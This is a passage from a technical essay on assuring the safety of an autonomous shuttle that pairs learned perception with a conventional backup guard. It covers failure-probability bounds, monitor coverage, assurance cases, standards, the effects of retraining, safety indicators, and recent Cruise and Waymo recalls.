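This argument requires a much stronger claim about B. A p_B of 10⁻² means that if many teams built such a channel and checked it in the same way, about one channel in 100 would have a dangerous fault. Evidence for a low p_B includes an accurate formal specification, a proof that the software meets it, and tests without a failure. A single failure in those tests invalidates the claim, and Littlewood and Rushby would then replace the whole channel.

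They consider values between 10⁻² and 10⁻⁴ credible but admit that nobody has experience in assessing such probabilities. Strigini and Wright address how to justify such values in *Conservative claims for the probability of perfection*. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues extend the approach to a channel that is only "quasi-perfect" in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*. This may suit real guards better, because an assessor may believe that a guard fails extremely rarely but not that it can never fail.

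### What the bound leaves out

Littlewood and Rushby leave hardware faults out of their analysis. In the shuttle, a broken guard computer matters only on demands where the learned pair has also failed, but every layer depends on the brakes. If the brakes fail on one demand in 10 million, they account for all the failures the target allows.

Assessors' doubts about the two channels may also have a common source. If A fails in a test, they may suspect that its developers misunderstood the safety requirement, and then they have reason to doubt B as well. Littlewood and Rushby cover this by adding an allowance, C, for causes common to both channels:

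$$P(\text{system fails on a demand}) \le C + p_A \times p_B$$

They suggest a C of 10⁻⁵, which is 100 times the shuttle's target. With that allowance, no guard could bring the shuttle within its target. They think the real probability of a common cause could be as low as 10⁻⁷, but they chose the larger figure to allow for the link between the assessors' doubts. For a simple monitor that checks a very different property from the system it guards, they would allow only for sensors and other equipment that the two share. The shuttle's assessors could argue for the same treatment, but they would have to show that this smaller allowance is well below 10⁻⁷.

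A guard can also work as specified and still do harm. In May 1997, the pilots of American Airlines Flight 903 were trying to recover from a series of stalls. A monitor on the aircraft treated roll rates above 40 degrees a second as implausible and therefore as a sign of a failed data connection. The aircraft was rolling that fast, so the monitor triggered a reset, and the main flight displays went blank for a while.

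Littlewood and Rushby conclude that a monitored property matches the danger it stands for well on some demands and poorly on others. Engineers therefore have to express the match as a rate rather than as perfection. The same is true of the shuttle's guard. Its lidar rule guarantees a stop only for obstacles that are stationary or moving away, so it cannot be a perfect guard against collisions, even if its software is flawless.

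### The shuttle's total

The calculation therefore has to separate the pair's failures that the guard is designed to handle from those that it is not. Let c be the guard's coverage, the share of the pair's failures that the guard is designed to detect and handle. Let q be the probability that the guard is imperfect on those covered failures. For the share 1 − c, the calculation assumes that the guard gives no protection. For the share c, Littlewood and Rushby's result applies. The shuttle's pfd is then at most

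$$10^{-4} \times \left[(1-c) + cq\right]$$

The table shows the result for several values. The last column is for a fleet of 1,000 shuttles, which together encounter about four million demands a year.

| Coverage, c | Probability that the guard is imperfect, q | Upper bound on pfd | Collisions a year at that bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10⁻² | 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 44 |
| 90% | 10⁻⁴ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 40 |
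| 99% | 10⁻⁴ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 4 |
| 99.91% | 10⁻⁴ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.4 |
| 100% | 10⁻² | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 4 |
| 100% | 10⁻⁴ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.04 |

At 90% coverage, making the guard's software 100 times less likely to contain a fault hardly changes the result, because nearly all the remaining collisions are ones the guard was not designed to prevent. At full coverage, q determines the result and must be no more than 10⁻³ to meet the target. If q is 10⁻⁴, the guard must cover about 99.91% of the pair's failures.

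A q of 10⁻⁴ is at the optimistic end of Littlewood and Rushby's range. The lidar guard's proof covers only part of its software, so it does not yet justify that value.

The results are averages over what the assessor does not know. With full coverage and a q of 10⁻², the average of four collisions a year combines two possibilities. There is a 99% chance that the guards prevent every collision in this calculation, and a 1% chance that all 1,000 shuttles carry the same fault, which could cause as many as 400 collisions a year. A town might reasonably object to that risk even if it accepted the average.

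The pair's figure of 10⁻⁴ is also uncertain. The invented log used to estimate it is consistent with a rate as high as 2.6 in 10,000, which would make every bound in the table 2.6 times as large.

### Why coverage is the hardest number

Coverage, c, is the fraction of the pair's failures that fall within the guard's design scope, and these failures may be very different from ordinary demands. Suppose the shuttle meets a million demands, of which 950,000 involve stationary obstacles and 50,000 involve people or vehicles moving into its path. The guard is designed for the stationary obstacles, which make up 95% of all demands. If the pair fails on 40 of the stationary obstacles and 60 of the moving ones, c is 40%. The bound is then 6 × 10⁻⁵, or 600 times the target.

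The guard's coverage is likely to be low if the pair and the guard tend to fail in the same conditions. Haze, for example, may make both learned channels miss a pedestrian and also shorten the range of the guard's lidar. The guard does not cover those failures, even if the pedestrian is standing still.

Testers could collect failures of the pair and check how many the guard covers. To be 95% confident that the guard misses no more than 0.09% of them, they would need to collect about 3,300 failures and find that the guard covers every one. The pair fails once in 10,000 demands, so collecting that many failures would take about 33 million demands, which is more than the 30 million needed to test the whole shuttle directly.

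Most of the evidence for coverage therefore has to come from methods other than counting failures. Engineers can use physics, as in the proof that a lidar must detect an upright obstacle of a certain size. They can also change the route to reduce uncovered dangers, for example by fencing off a cycle path or adding a signal that stops other traffic at a junction. A lower target, such as 90% coverage, is easier to test. It would require about 30 failures, all of them covered, and the pair would produce that many in 300,000 demands.

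The calculation also relies on the learned pair. An argument at the dependability end of Bloomfield and Rushby's spectrum would not, so the 10⁻⁴ in the formula would become 1 and c would apply to all demands. Even with 99.91% coverage and a q of 10⁻⁴, the bound would be only 10⁻³, so the shuttle can't reach its target without some trust in its machine learning.

### A model of hazards on the road

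The shuttle's formula covers only obstacles that perception misses, but a vehicle can also detect an obstacle and then respond badly. In *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections* (2025), Popov, Strigini and colleagues combine both kinds of failure in one model.

At any moment, the simulated car is in one of eight states, defined by whether it is at an intersection or between intersections, whether it is driving faster or slower than 15 metres per second, and whether it needs to brake for a hazard. When a hazard arises, the perception system either detects it on time or misses it for a short period. The hazard then ends harmlessly or in an accident. Accidents count as serious at the higher speeds and minor at the lower ones. The software calculates the probability of an accident over a given number of driving hours.

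The inputs differ greatly in quality:

| Input | Value | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| How often the car moves between the eight states | A separate rate for each change | Recordings of human drivers on multi-lane roads |
| How long perception overlooks a hazard | 0.8 to 2.9 seconds on average | The team's earlier work |
| Chance that perception overlooks a hazard | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻³ | Assumed |
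| Accident rate after timely detection | Zero, 10⁻⁶ or 10⁻⁵ | Assumed |
| Accident rate after late detection | Up to 10⁻³ in the combined tests | Assumed |

Popov and colleagues define the failure rate of the "driving policy", which includes the planner and its safety monitors, as the rate of accidents after a hazard is detected in time. With perfect perception and a policy failure rate of 10⁻⁵, the car had a 1.2% chance of a serious accident in 9,100 hours, just over a year of non-stop driving. With a perfect policy and a perception miss rate of 10⁻³, the chance was about 0.1%. The team describes the difference as two orders of magnitude, but these figures differ by a factor of 12.

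The combined tests varied perception's miss rate by a factor of 100, and the accident rate after late detection by the same factor. Neither had much effect on the result, which depended almost entirely on the policy's failure rate after timely detection. The paper concludes that the driving policy, including its safety monitors, dominates the risk.

That conclusion follows largely from the assumed inputs. In these tests, perception missed at most one hazard in 10,000, and the accident rate after late detection was at most 10⁻³. Their product is at most 10⁻⁷, a hundredth of the policy failure rate of 10⁻⁵. If these are hourly rates, like the others in the model, and a hazard lasts five seconds, about one late detection in 700,000 leads to an accident. Perception would become the larger source of risk if more than roughly one late detection in 7,000 caused one.

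In the model, late detection may often be harmless because the hazards include routine events, such as a car ahead slowing down. The shuttle's demands include only obstacles it would otherwise hit, so missing one is far more dangerous. The model also treats all accidents below 15 metres per second as minor, a threshold based on injuries to people in cars. The shuttle never exceeds 7 metres per second, but it could still seriously injure a pedestrian.

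The model is more useful for showing which numbers matter than for estimating the shuttle's risk. The shuttle's risk budget, for instance, must allow for bad decisions. Suppose the planner chooses a dangerous path on one demand in 100,000 even though the world model is correct, and the action guard stops 99 in 100 of those plans. The remaining failures occur on 10⁻⁷ of demands, which equals the entire target. If the engineers reserve half the target for such failures and reduce them to that level, the backup guard must cover 99.96% of the pair's missed obstacles instead of 99.91%.

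### The assurance case

The calculation is only as good as the reasons for believing each number in it, and engineers have to set out those reasons in the assurance case. Bloomfield and colleagues say the case should at least describe the system and its surroundings, state how much people need to trust the system, and show that it is trustworthy enough to deploy and will remain so.

Their templates also make room for "defeaters", which are reasons to doubt the case. Some contradict a claim directly, such as a recording in which the guard failed to brake. Others weaken the support for it, such as the discovery that nobody tested the guard near steam. A case for the shuttle might include these claims:

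| Claim | Evidence | Main objection |
|---|---|---|
| The safety requirements cover the important hazards | Hazard analysis, incident records and outside review | Nobody can list every hazard, and each new guard can add some |
| The learned pair fails on at most 10⁻⁴ of demands | A random sample of real demands, with labels made independently of both channels | Rare scenes that defeat both channels may be missing |
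| The action guard stops enough dangerous plans | Proof of its rules, and tests with deliberately bad plans | It shares the world model and any errors in it |
| The backup guard has no dangerous fault on covered failures (q) | A specification, proofs, code review and failure-free tests | The proof may assume things about the sensor that are false on the street |
| The backup guard covers 99.91% of the pair's failures (c) | Detection physics, analysis of known failures and staged tests | The pair's future failures may differ from those already found |
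| No shared cause is likely to defeat several layers | Separate sensors, computers and power, with deliberate fault tests | The layers still share brakes, weather and perhaps a requirement |
| Unnecessary stops are rare and safe enough | Long runs without a demand, and traffic simulation | Pressure to reduce them may weaken the guard |

Bloomfield and Rushby describe an aviation example of the first objection in the table. In their example, engineers who add a fire-suppression system to protect an aircraft's electronics must then consider what happens if that system fails. Similarly, an emergency brake on a shuttle protects people in front of it but endangers standing passengers.

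The claims in the table prove that the whole shuttle is safe only once somebody has shown that they fit together. Bloomfield and colleagues put that reasoning in a separate "side claim". For the shuttle, the side claim would justify the formula, including the assumption that c and q use the same definition of a covered failure. If the team working on c counts a crouching child as covered, but the team working on q proves the software only for taller obstacles, the total leaves out the risk to that child.

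The assessor's doubts add up as well. Littlewood and Rushby cite a later result that allows assessors to "multiply the claims and add the doubts". Someone who is 95% confident in one limit and 90% confident in another can be at least 85% confident in their product. If the shuttle's assessors are 95% confident in each of the three limits (for the pair, for c and for q), they can be only 85% confident in the bound.

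### How layers lose their separation

An incident on an Airbus A340 in February 2005 shows how a sensible wish to avoid false alarms can connect two layers. Two computers controlled the movement of fuel between the tanks, and the aircraft used the outputs of whichever one appeared healthier. On a flight from Hong Kong to London, the selected computer could not send its commands, so fuel never reached the tanks that needed it. Two engines stopped, although other tanks still held plenty of fuel.

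A separate device monitored the fuel levels and could generate a low-fuel warning, but the warning computer ignored it unless both fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby think this rule was probably meant to prevent false alarms, since the fuel computers had better data. But it made the warning depend on the same mistaken judgement of the fuel computers' health that had caused the problem. Littlewood and Rushby suggest monitoring how the fuel was distributed among the tanks, which would have revealed the fault much earlier and with little risk of false alarms.

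The shuttle's designers face the same temptation. If the guard often brakes for steam, they could let the learned perception cancel the braking whenever it reports a clear road with high confidence. The ride would be smoother, but the guard would no longer protect anyone on the demands where the pair wrongly reports a clear road, even though c and q could appear unchanged in the safety calculation.

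False stops also need their own budget, because they can happen at any moment, not only when there is a demand. Littlewood and Rushby estimate that where a false alarm has serious consequences, a monitor may need a probability of imperfection as low as 10⁻⁶ for that kind of failure. If tests show that false alarms are rare, about 10⁻³ could be enough. They also recommend reducing the harm from each false alarm, which for the shuttle means braking more gently when the distance allows.

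Existing evidence for learned sensors is far from what the shuttle needs. In one of Bloomfield and colleagues' example claims from 2021, two object detectors with different cameras each find 85% of objects. Even if the detectors fail independently, both miss a vehicle about 2% of the time, which is 200 times the shuttle's figure for its pair. The examples are illustrative and modern detectors are better, but the shuttle's assessors would need much stronger evidence than a good benchmark score.

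### What standards allow

British nuclear practice limits how much reliability anyone may claim. Littlewood and Rushby report that assessors commonly accept nothing better than about 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵ for any system, and that nuclear guidance recommends a limit of 10⁻⁵ for common-cause failures. Under those limits, the shuttle's operator could not claim 10⁻⁷ no matter how many layers it added.

Aviation gives more explicit credit for a guard, and ASTM F3269 already describes how to use one to contain an aircraft function that is hard to assure. Aviation guidance also grades how rigorously engineers must develop a function, with Level A the strictest. When Littlewood and Rushby wrote, this guidance suggested that a Level C operational channel with a Level A monitor could meet a Level A requirement. SAE, which publishes the guidance, has since revised it, most recently as ARP4754B in 2023, so designers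 need to check that edition for the combinations it permits. Level C also still calls for developers to verify software against written requirements, which is especially difficult for learned perception.

For cars, the 2018 edition of ISO 26262 grades safety requirements from A to D, with D the strictest. Designers who divide a D requirement between independent parts can use two B requirements, or a C and an A. They can also give one part the full D requirement and develop the other under ordinary quality management. The last option resembles the shuttle's rigorously built guard behind learned channels. But the guard must then meet the whole requirement, and a guard that covers only stationary obstacles cannot meet a requirement that includes cyclists.

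Designers cannot multiply these grades as if they were failure probabilities. ISO 26262 sets numerical targets for random hardware faults and deals with design mistakes through the development process. Two B-grade detectors trained on the same photographs could both be developed under the prescribed process and still miss the same person. Popov and colleagues note that the traditional functional-safety approach is known to be problematic for machine learning.

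ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, calls for a safety assurance argument for AI components in road vehicles. The shuttle's developers can use it to organise their evidence about training data, testing and the limits of the learned channels. They would still have to justify the figures for joint failures and coverage with evidence from their own vehicle and route.

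## Keeping the layers effective after deployment

The figures for joint failures and coverage apply only to the software version the engineers tested. If a supplier later retrains the shuttle's camera channel, the learned pair may fail on different demands. That can change the pair's failure rate and c, the share of those failures that the backup guard is designed to handle. The probability that the guard has a dangerous fault, q, stays the same because nobody has altered the guard.

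Suppose the pair fails on 100 demands in a million and the guard covers 90 of them. An update fixes 80 of the covered failures and none of the others. The pair now fails on only 20 demands in a million, but c has fallen from 90% to 50%, and the shuttle is no safer because the same 10 demands still get past every layer. If the update also makes the pair fail on five new demands that the guard does not cover, collisions rise by 50%, even though the pair fails only a quarter as often as it did before the update.

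This pattern is plausible because extra training data mostly show common situations, such as a parked car ahead, and a simple guard already handles many of those.

### Retraining faults

Retraining can adjust weights throughout a neural network, so developers cannot tell in advance which outputs will change. Bloomfield and colleagues measured the effect on a network that classified computer-network traffic as clean or as an attack. They trained it on 40% of about a million recorded sessions, then retrained it on those sessions plus another 40%. They tested both versions on the same 170,603 other sessions.

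Accuracy rose from 97.7% to 99%, but the new version misclassified 784 sessions that the old one had classified correctly. These errors, which the team calls regression faults, make up less than 0.5% of the test but nearly half of the new version's errors, which total about 1,700.

Detecting network attacks is not a perception task, so the proportion could be very different for the shuttle's detectors. The team also found regression faults in ensembles, and knows of no theory guaranteeing that the benefits of retraining outweigh these faults.

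Bloomfield and colleagues point out that a camera network may compensate for a particular weakness in a lidar channel, and may stop doing so after retraining. They did not test this, but the shuttle's invented log of 30,000 demands illustrates how it could happen. The cameras missed 33 obstacles and the radar and lidar missed 33, including three that the cameras also missed. Suppose retraining fixes 18 of the camera misses, all on obstacles that the radar and lidar had detected, but makes the cameras miss five obstacles that they used to detect. Three of those five are people standing against metal railings, whom the radar and lidar had also missed. Camera misses fall from 33 to 20, but joint misses double from three to six.

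### A safer driver with a less useful monitor

If a guard's coverage, c, stayed constant, assessors could measure it once and estimate each new version's accident rate by multiplying its failure rate by 1 − c. This would take much less testing than measuring the accident rate of the whole vehicle. *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors* (Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli, 2022) tested whether this shortcut is safe.

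One experiment trained a neural network to drive a car in the CARLA simulator and saved five versions as training progressed. The safety monitor, which was the same for all five, was conventional software that tracked obstacles with lidar and applied the brakes. Each version drove 2,400 scenarios, combining 150 starting points, four levels of traffic and four random variations.

The car first drove each scenario without the monitor until it crashed or arrived. The team then replayed the recorded trip with the monitor on, but let the monitor brake only in the last two seconds before the crash. An earlier false alarm could have delayed the car so that it never met the same hazard. Coverage was the share of crashes that the monitor prevented.

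The table compares the second version with the fifth, which had more training.

| Traffic | Crashes per km without the monitor | Crashes prevented by the monitor | Crashes per km with the monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.50, then 0.29 | 76%, then 57% | 0.120, then 0.125 |
| Twice as many pedestrians | 0.48, then 0.32 | 73%, then 54% | 0.130, then 0.147 |
| Twice as many vehicles | 0.69, then 0.51 | 75%, then 60% | 0.173, then 0.204 |
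| Twice as many of both | 0.74, then 0.55 | 74%, then 60% | 0.192, then 0.220 |

At every level of traffic, the extra training made the driver safer without the monitor but less safe with it. With twice as many vehicles, the fifth version alone crashed 26% less often than the second, but with the monitor it crashed 18% more often. An assessor who applied the second version's coverage to the fifth would have underestimated its average crash rate by 39%.

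Training does not always have this effect. Between the first and second versions, the crash rate in normal traffic fell by almost half while coverage stayed at 76%, so the monitored car became safer too. The monitor also reduced crashes for every version, although the test did not allow it to cause any.

Terrosi and colleagues present the result as proof that the effect can occur, not as an estimate of how often it does. All five versions came from one short training process, and even the fifth crashed about every 3.4 kilometres in normal traffic. The 4% increase in normal traffic could easily be due to chance. Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment with a better-trained driver.

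*Keeping Shielded Data-Driven Controllers Safe Under System Evolution via Model Consistency* (2026) examines what happens when a machine changes but its guard stays the same. Collisions occurred mainly when the brakes were weak or the machine was heavy. Correcting the guard's values removed the collisions across the tested range, but the guard then intervened more often when the brakes were weak.

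The shuttle could have the same problem without any software update. Its lidar guard is designed for braking at 4 metres per second squared, which gives a stopping distance of 9.5 metres at full speed. If worn brakes or a full load of passengers reduced the braking to 3 metres per second squared, the shuttle would need 11.5 metres. If the guard still allowed only 9.5 metres, the shuttle would hit a stationary obstacle at about 12.5 kilometres an hour.

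### Testing each update

The shuttle's engineers could use the following procedure for every update:

1. Run the old and new versions on the same recorded demands and compare them item by item. Examine every demand that went from right to wrong, starting with those that involve a person in the shuttle's path.
2. Run the new version alongside the other channel and count joint misses, separately for each set of conditions.
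3. Replay the new version's failures with the guard and calculate c again.
4. Run the whole shuttle through the same simulated scenarios with and without the guard.
5. Release the update to a few vehicles, having decided in advance which results would make the operator restore the old version.

Item-by-item comparison is useful even when failures are rare. Three extra joint misses in 30,000 demands are too few to show reliably that the joint failure rate has risen, but engineers can investigate each one, and none of them would show up in a comparison of average accuracy. The engineers also need to add fresh recordings regularly, because developers who keep correcting errors on one test set will eventually fit their software to it.

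The third step will have only a few real joint misses to work with, so the engineers also need staged obstacles and simulation.

Simulating the whole vehicle can reveal problems that testing a component on its own misses. Ferreira and colleagues cite a study in which simulation exposed safety violations that offline tests had missed. But the simulator must give repeatable results. When Bloomfield and colleagues tested their golf cart's software in a virtual street, the timing varied between runs, so if results changed after an update, the update was not necessarily the cause. Running the old version several times first would show how much the results vary without an update.

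A staged release provides only limited evidence. Ten shuttles meet about 3,300 demands in a month. Even with no joint misses, this puts an upper limit of only about 1 in 1,000 on the joint failure rate, ten times the rate the engineers claim. The release may reveal an update that has gone badly wrong, but it cannot replace the earlier steps. Koopman's objection to phased releases would apply if the release were the main evidence.

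Updates to the guard need the same tests, especially if they are meant to reduce false stops. The golf cart sometimes classified an object at a safe, fixed distance as too close, and a single braking instruction then forced it to stop completely. The team proposed braking only after several consecutive signals, which would prevent many false stops but delay every necessary one.

### Safety performance indicators

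Once an update is in service, the operator needs early signs that a claim in the assurance case may no longer be true. A safety performance indicator (SPI) ties a measurement and its threshold to such a claim. Bloomfield and Rushby say that UL 4600, a standard for evaluating autonomous products, has extensive requirements for SPIs.

They give the example of a car that must not hit pedestrians, with the supporting claim that it keeps at least a metre away from them. The car will probably break that rule far more often than it hits anyone, so engineers can use the breaches to spot problems before there is an accident. If one car has too many breaches, its sensors may be dirty or faulty. If the whole fleet has too many, the design or its assurance case may be wrong. Such breaches are leading indicators, while lagging indicators, such as injuries, measure how well the system has performed so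 far.

For the shuttle, the first two expected values below follow from the earlier invented figures. The near-miss rate is a further invented value.

| Indicator | Expected per 1,000 hours | Threshold per 1,000 hours | Claim in doubt at the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guard stops for a real obstacle that both channels missed | 0.1 | 0.4 | The pair misses at most 1 demand in 10,000 |
| Real obstacles that only one channel detects | 2 | 3 | Each channel misses about 1.1 demands in 1,000 |
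| Near misses, in which the moving shuttle comes within a metre of a person | 5 | 6.5 | The planner and action guard keep a safe distance from people |

The engineers would calculate each rate over 10,000 hours, which takes ten shuttles about three months. If the events are independent and occur at the expected rates, each indicator still has about a 2% chance of reaching its threshold. Shorter periods would give faster warnings but more false ones. If an indicator reaches its threshold, the operator might lower the speed limit or restore the previous software while the engineers investigate.

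Someone has to review the disagreements before counting them, because most are false alarms. Each channel raises a false alarm about once every ten hours, so 1,000 hours produce about 200 disagreements over objects that do not exist and two over real obstacles. If the number of missed obstacles doubled, the total number of disagreements would rise by only about 1%.

Bloomfield and Rushby cite a statistical model in which finding and repairing faults makes a fleet much safer in the long run, even if the fleet keeps operating in the meantime and some repairs are imperfect. This is a good reason to act on the indicators, but a repair that involves retraining needs the same tests as any other update.

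### When the guard rarely intervenes

A low number of guard interventions may mean that the primary system is working well, or that the guard cannot detect obstacles. In 10,000 hours, the guard should stop the shuttle for about one obstacle that both learned channels missed. Even if everything is working as claimed, there is a 37% chance that the guard will make no such stops in that time. A guard with a misaligned lidar would also record none.

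The engineers can distinguish these cases by recording what the guard detects when it does not need to intervene. The shuttle meets about 1,000 demands in 1,000 hours, and the learned channels handle nearly all of them. The guard should still detect almost all the stationary obstacles among those demands. If its detection rate fell from 99% to 80%, the engineers could notice the drop within days. Staff could also put a dummy in front of the shuttle each morning and check that the guard orders a stop by itself.

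These checks show that the guard is working, but they do not measure c, because the obstacles the learned channels miss may be harder for the guard to detect too.

A rise in interventions may also mean that perception has become worse, that the route is busier, or that the guard is reacting to steam. Reviewing the recordings separates false stops from stops for real obstacles, and calculating the rate per demand as well as per hour accounts for any increase in traffic.

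### The Cruise crash

Indicators count only the events that somebody has thought to define. In San Francisco in 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian, who ended up beneath a Cruise robotaxi. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, the robotaxi then dragged the victim for several yards. The safe action was to stay still, so the robotaxi's layers had either misread the situation or responded to it wrongly.

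The shuttle's layers could fail in a similar way. After a collision, moving slowly to the side of the road is often sensible because it clears the traffic lane. The planner could propose that move, and the action guard would approve it if the world model showed an empty road. The backup guard would not block it either, because the roof lidar cannot detect obstacles close to the shuttle.

It would help to have a simple rule that the shuttle stays where it is after any contact until a person or sensors mounted underneath have confirmed that nobody is under it. The shuttle would need a reliable contact sensor but would not have to recognise a pedestrian. It could block a junction after a minor bump, so the operator would need staff who could respond quickly.

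Cruise lost its permission to operate in San Francisco, and Bloomfield and Rushby think its poor initial response to the incident probably contributed. They write elsewhere that in commercial aviation, operators report incidents promptly and investigators examine them dispassionately.

### Recalls and investigations in 2025 and 2026

The robotaxi company Waymo recently recalled 3,871 driverless vehicles after some entered freeway construction zones. In April 2026, its cars in Phoenix failed to recognise ramp-closure signs and drove past them into planned construction zones, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall Over A Dangerous Driving Glitch* (2026) reports at least 13 such incidents in Phoenix and San Francisco.

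Perception may not have been the only cause. According to CyberGuy's *Waymo recalls robotaxis over construction-zone risk*, Waymo told the regulator that the software might fail to recognise a construction zone or might prioritise avoiding other hazards on the freeway. A second perception channel could help detect zones that the first misses, but it would not correct a planner that prioritises the wrong hazard.

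Waymo stopped its freeway service in May and resumed it in July, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026). In November, three of its cars entered another closed construction area, and California banned the company's driverless cars from its freeways. The state said the November incidents happened after Waymo had taken corrective action, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Waymo then issued another recall over closed freeway lanes. It reported no collisions or injuries from these events, but this could be because other layers protected the workers or because nobody happened to be in the way.

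A separate recall in May 2026 concerned what the cars did after detecting a hazard. On faster roads, they might slow down but not stop for a flooded lane they could not cross, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* (2026) reports that the recall covered 3,791 vehicles, and regulators estimated that all of them had the defect. Adding vehicles that run the same software therefore provides no diversity against such a fault.

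These records show that a particular failure got past whatever protection the cars had, and they often identify the software involved. The shuttle's engineers can use them to design test scenes. But, as with the Tesla visibility investigation, the records leave out the occasions when a guard worked. They also rarely describe the channels and guards in enough detail to show which layer failed. So nobody can use them to calculate a guard's coverage or to compare layered designs with simpler ones.

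Recall reports sometimes link a fault to a software update. In December 2025, Waymo recalled about 3,000 vehicles because its cars had passed stopped school buses. That September, one car had slowed to 5 miles an hour for a bus and then driven on before the bus retracted its stop arm. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) lists the affected software as beginning with the 20 August 2025 release and ending before the 5 November release, which suggests that the August update introduced the fault.

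In November 2026, NHTSA began investigating whether the later update had failed to solve the problem. Most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had installed the update, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. Replaying the recorded violations would not be enough to test such a fix, because the next bus may stop on a different road, in different light, with a van hiding part of its stop arm.
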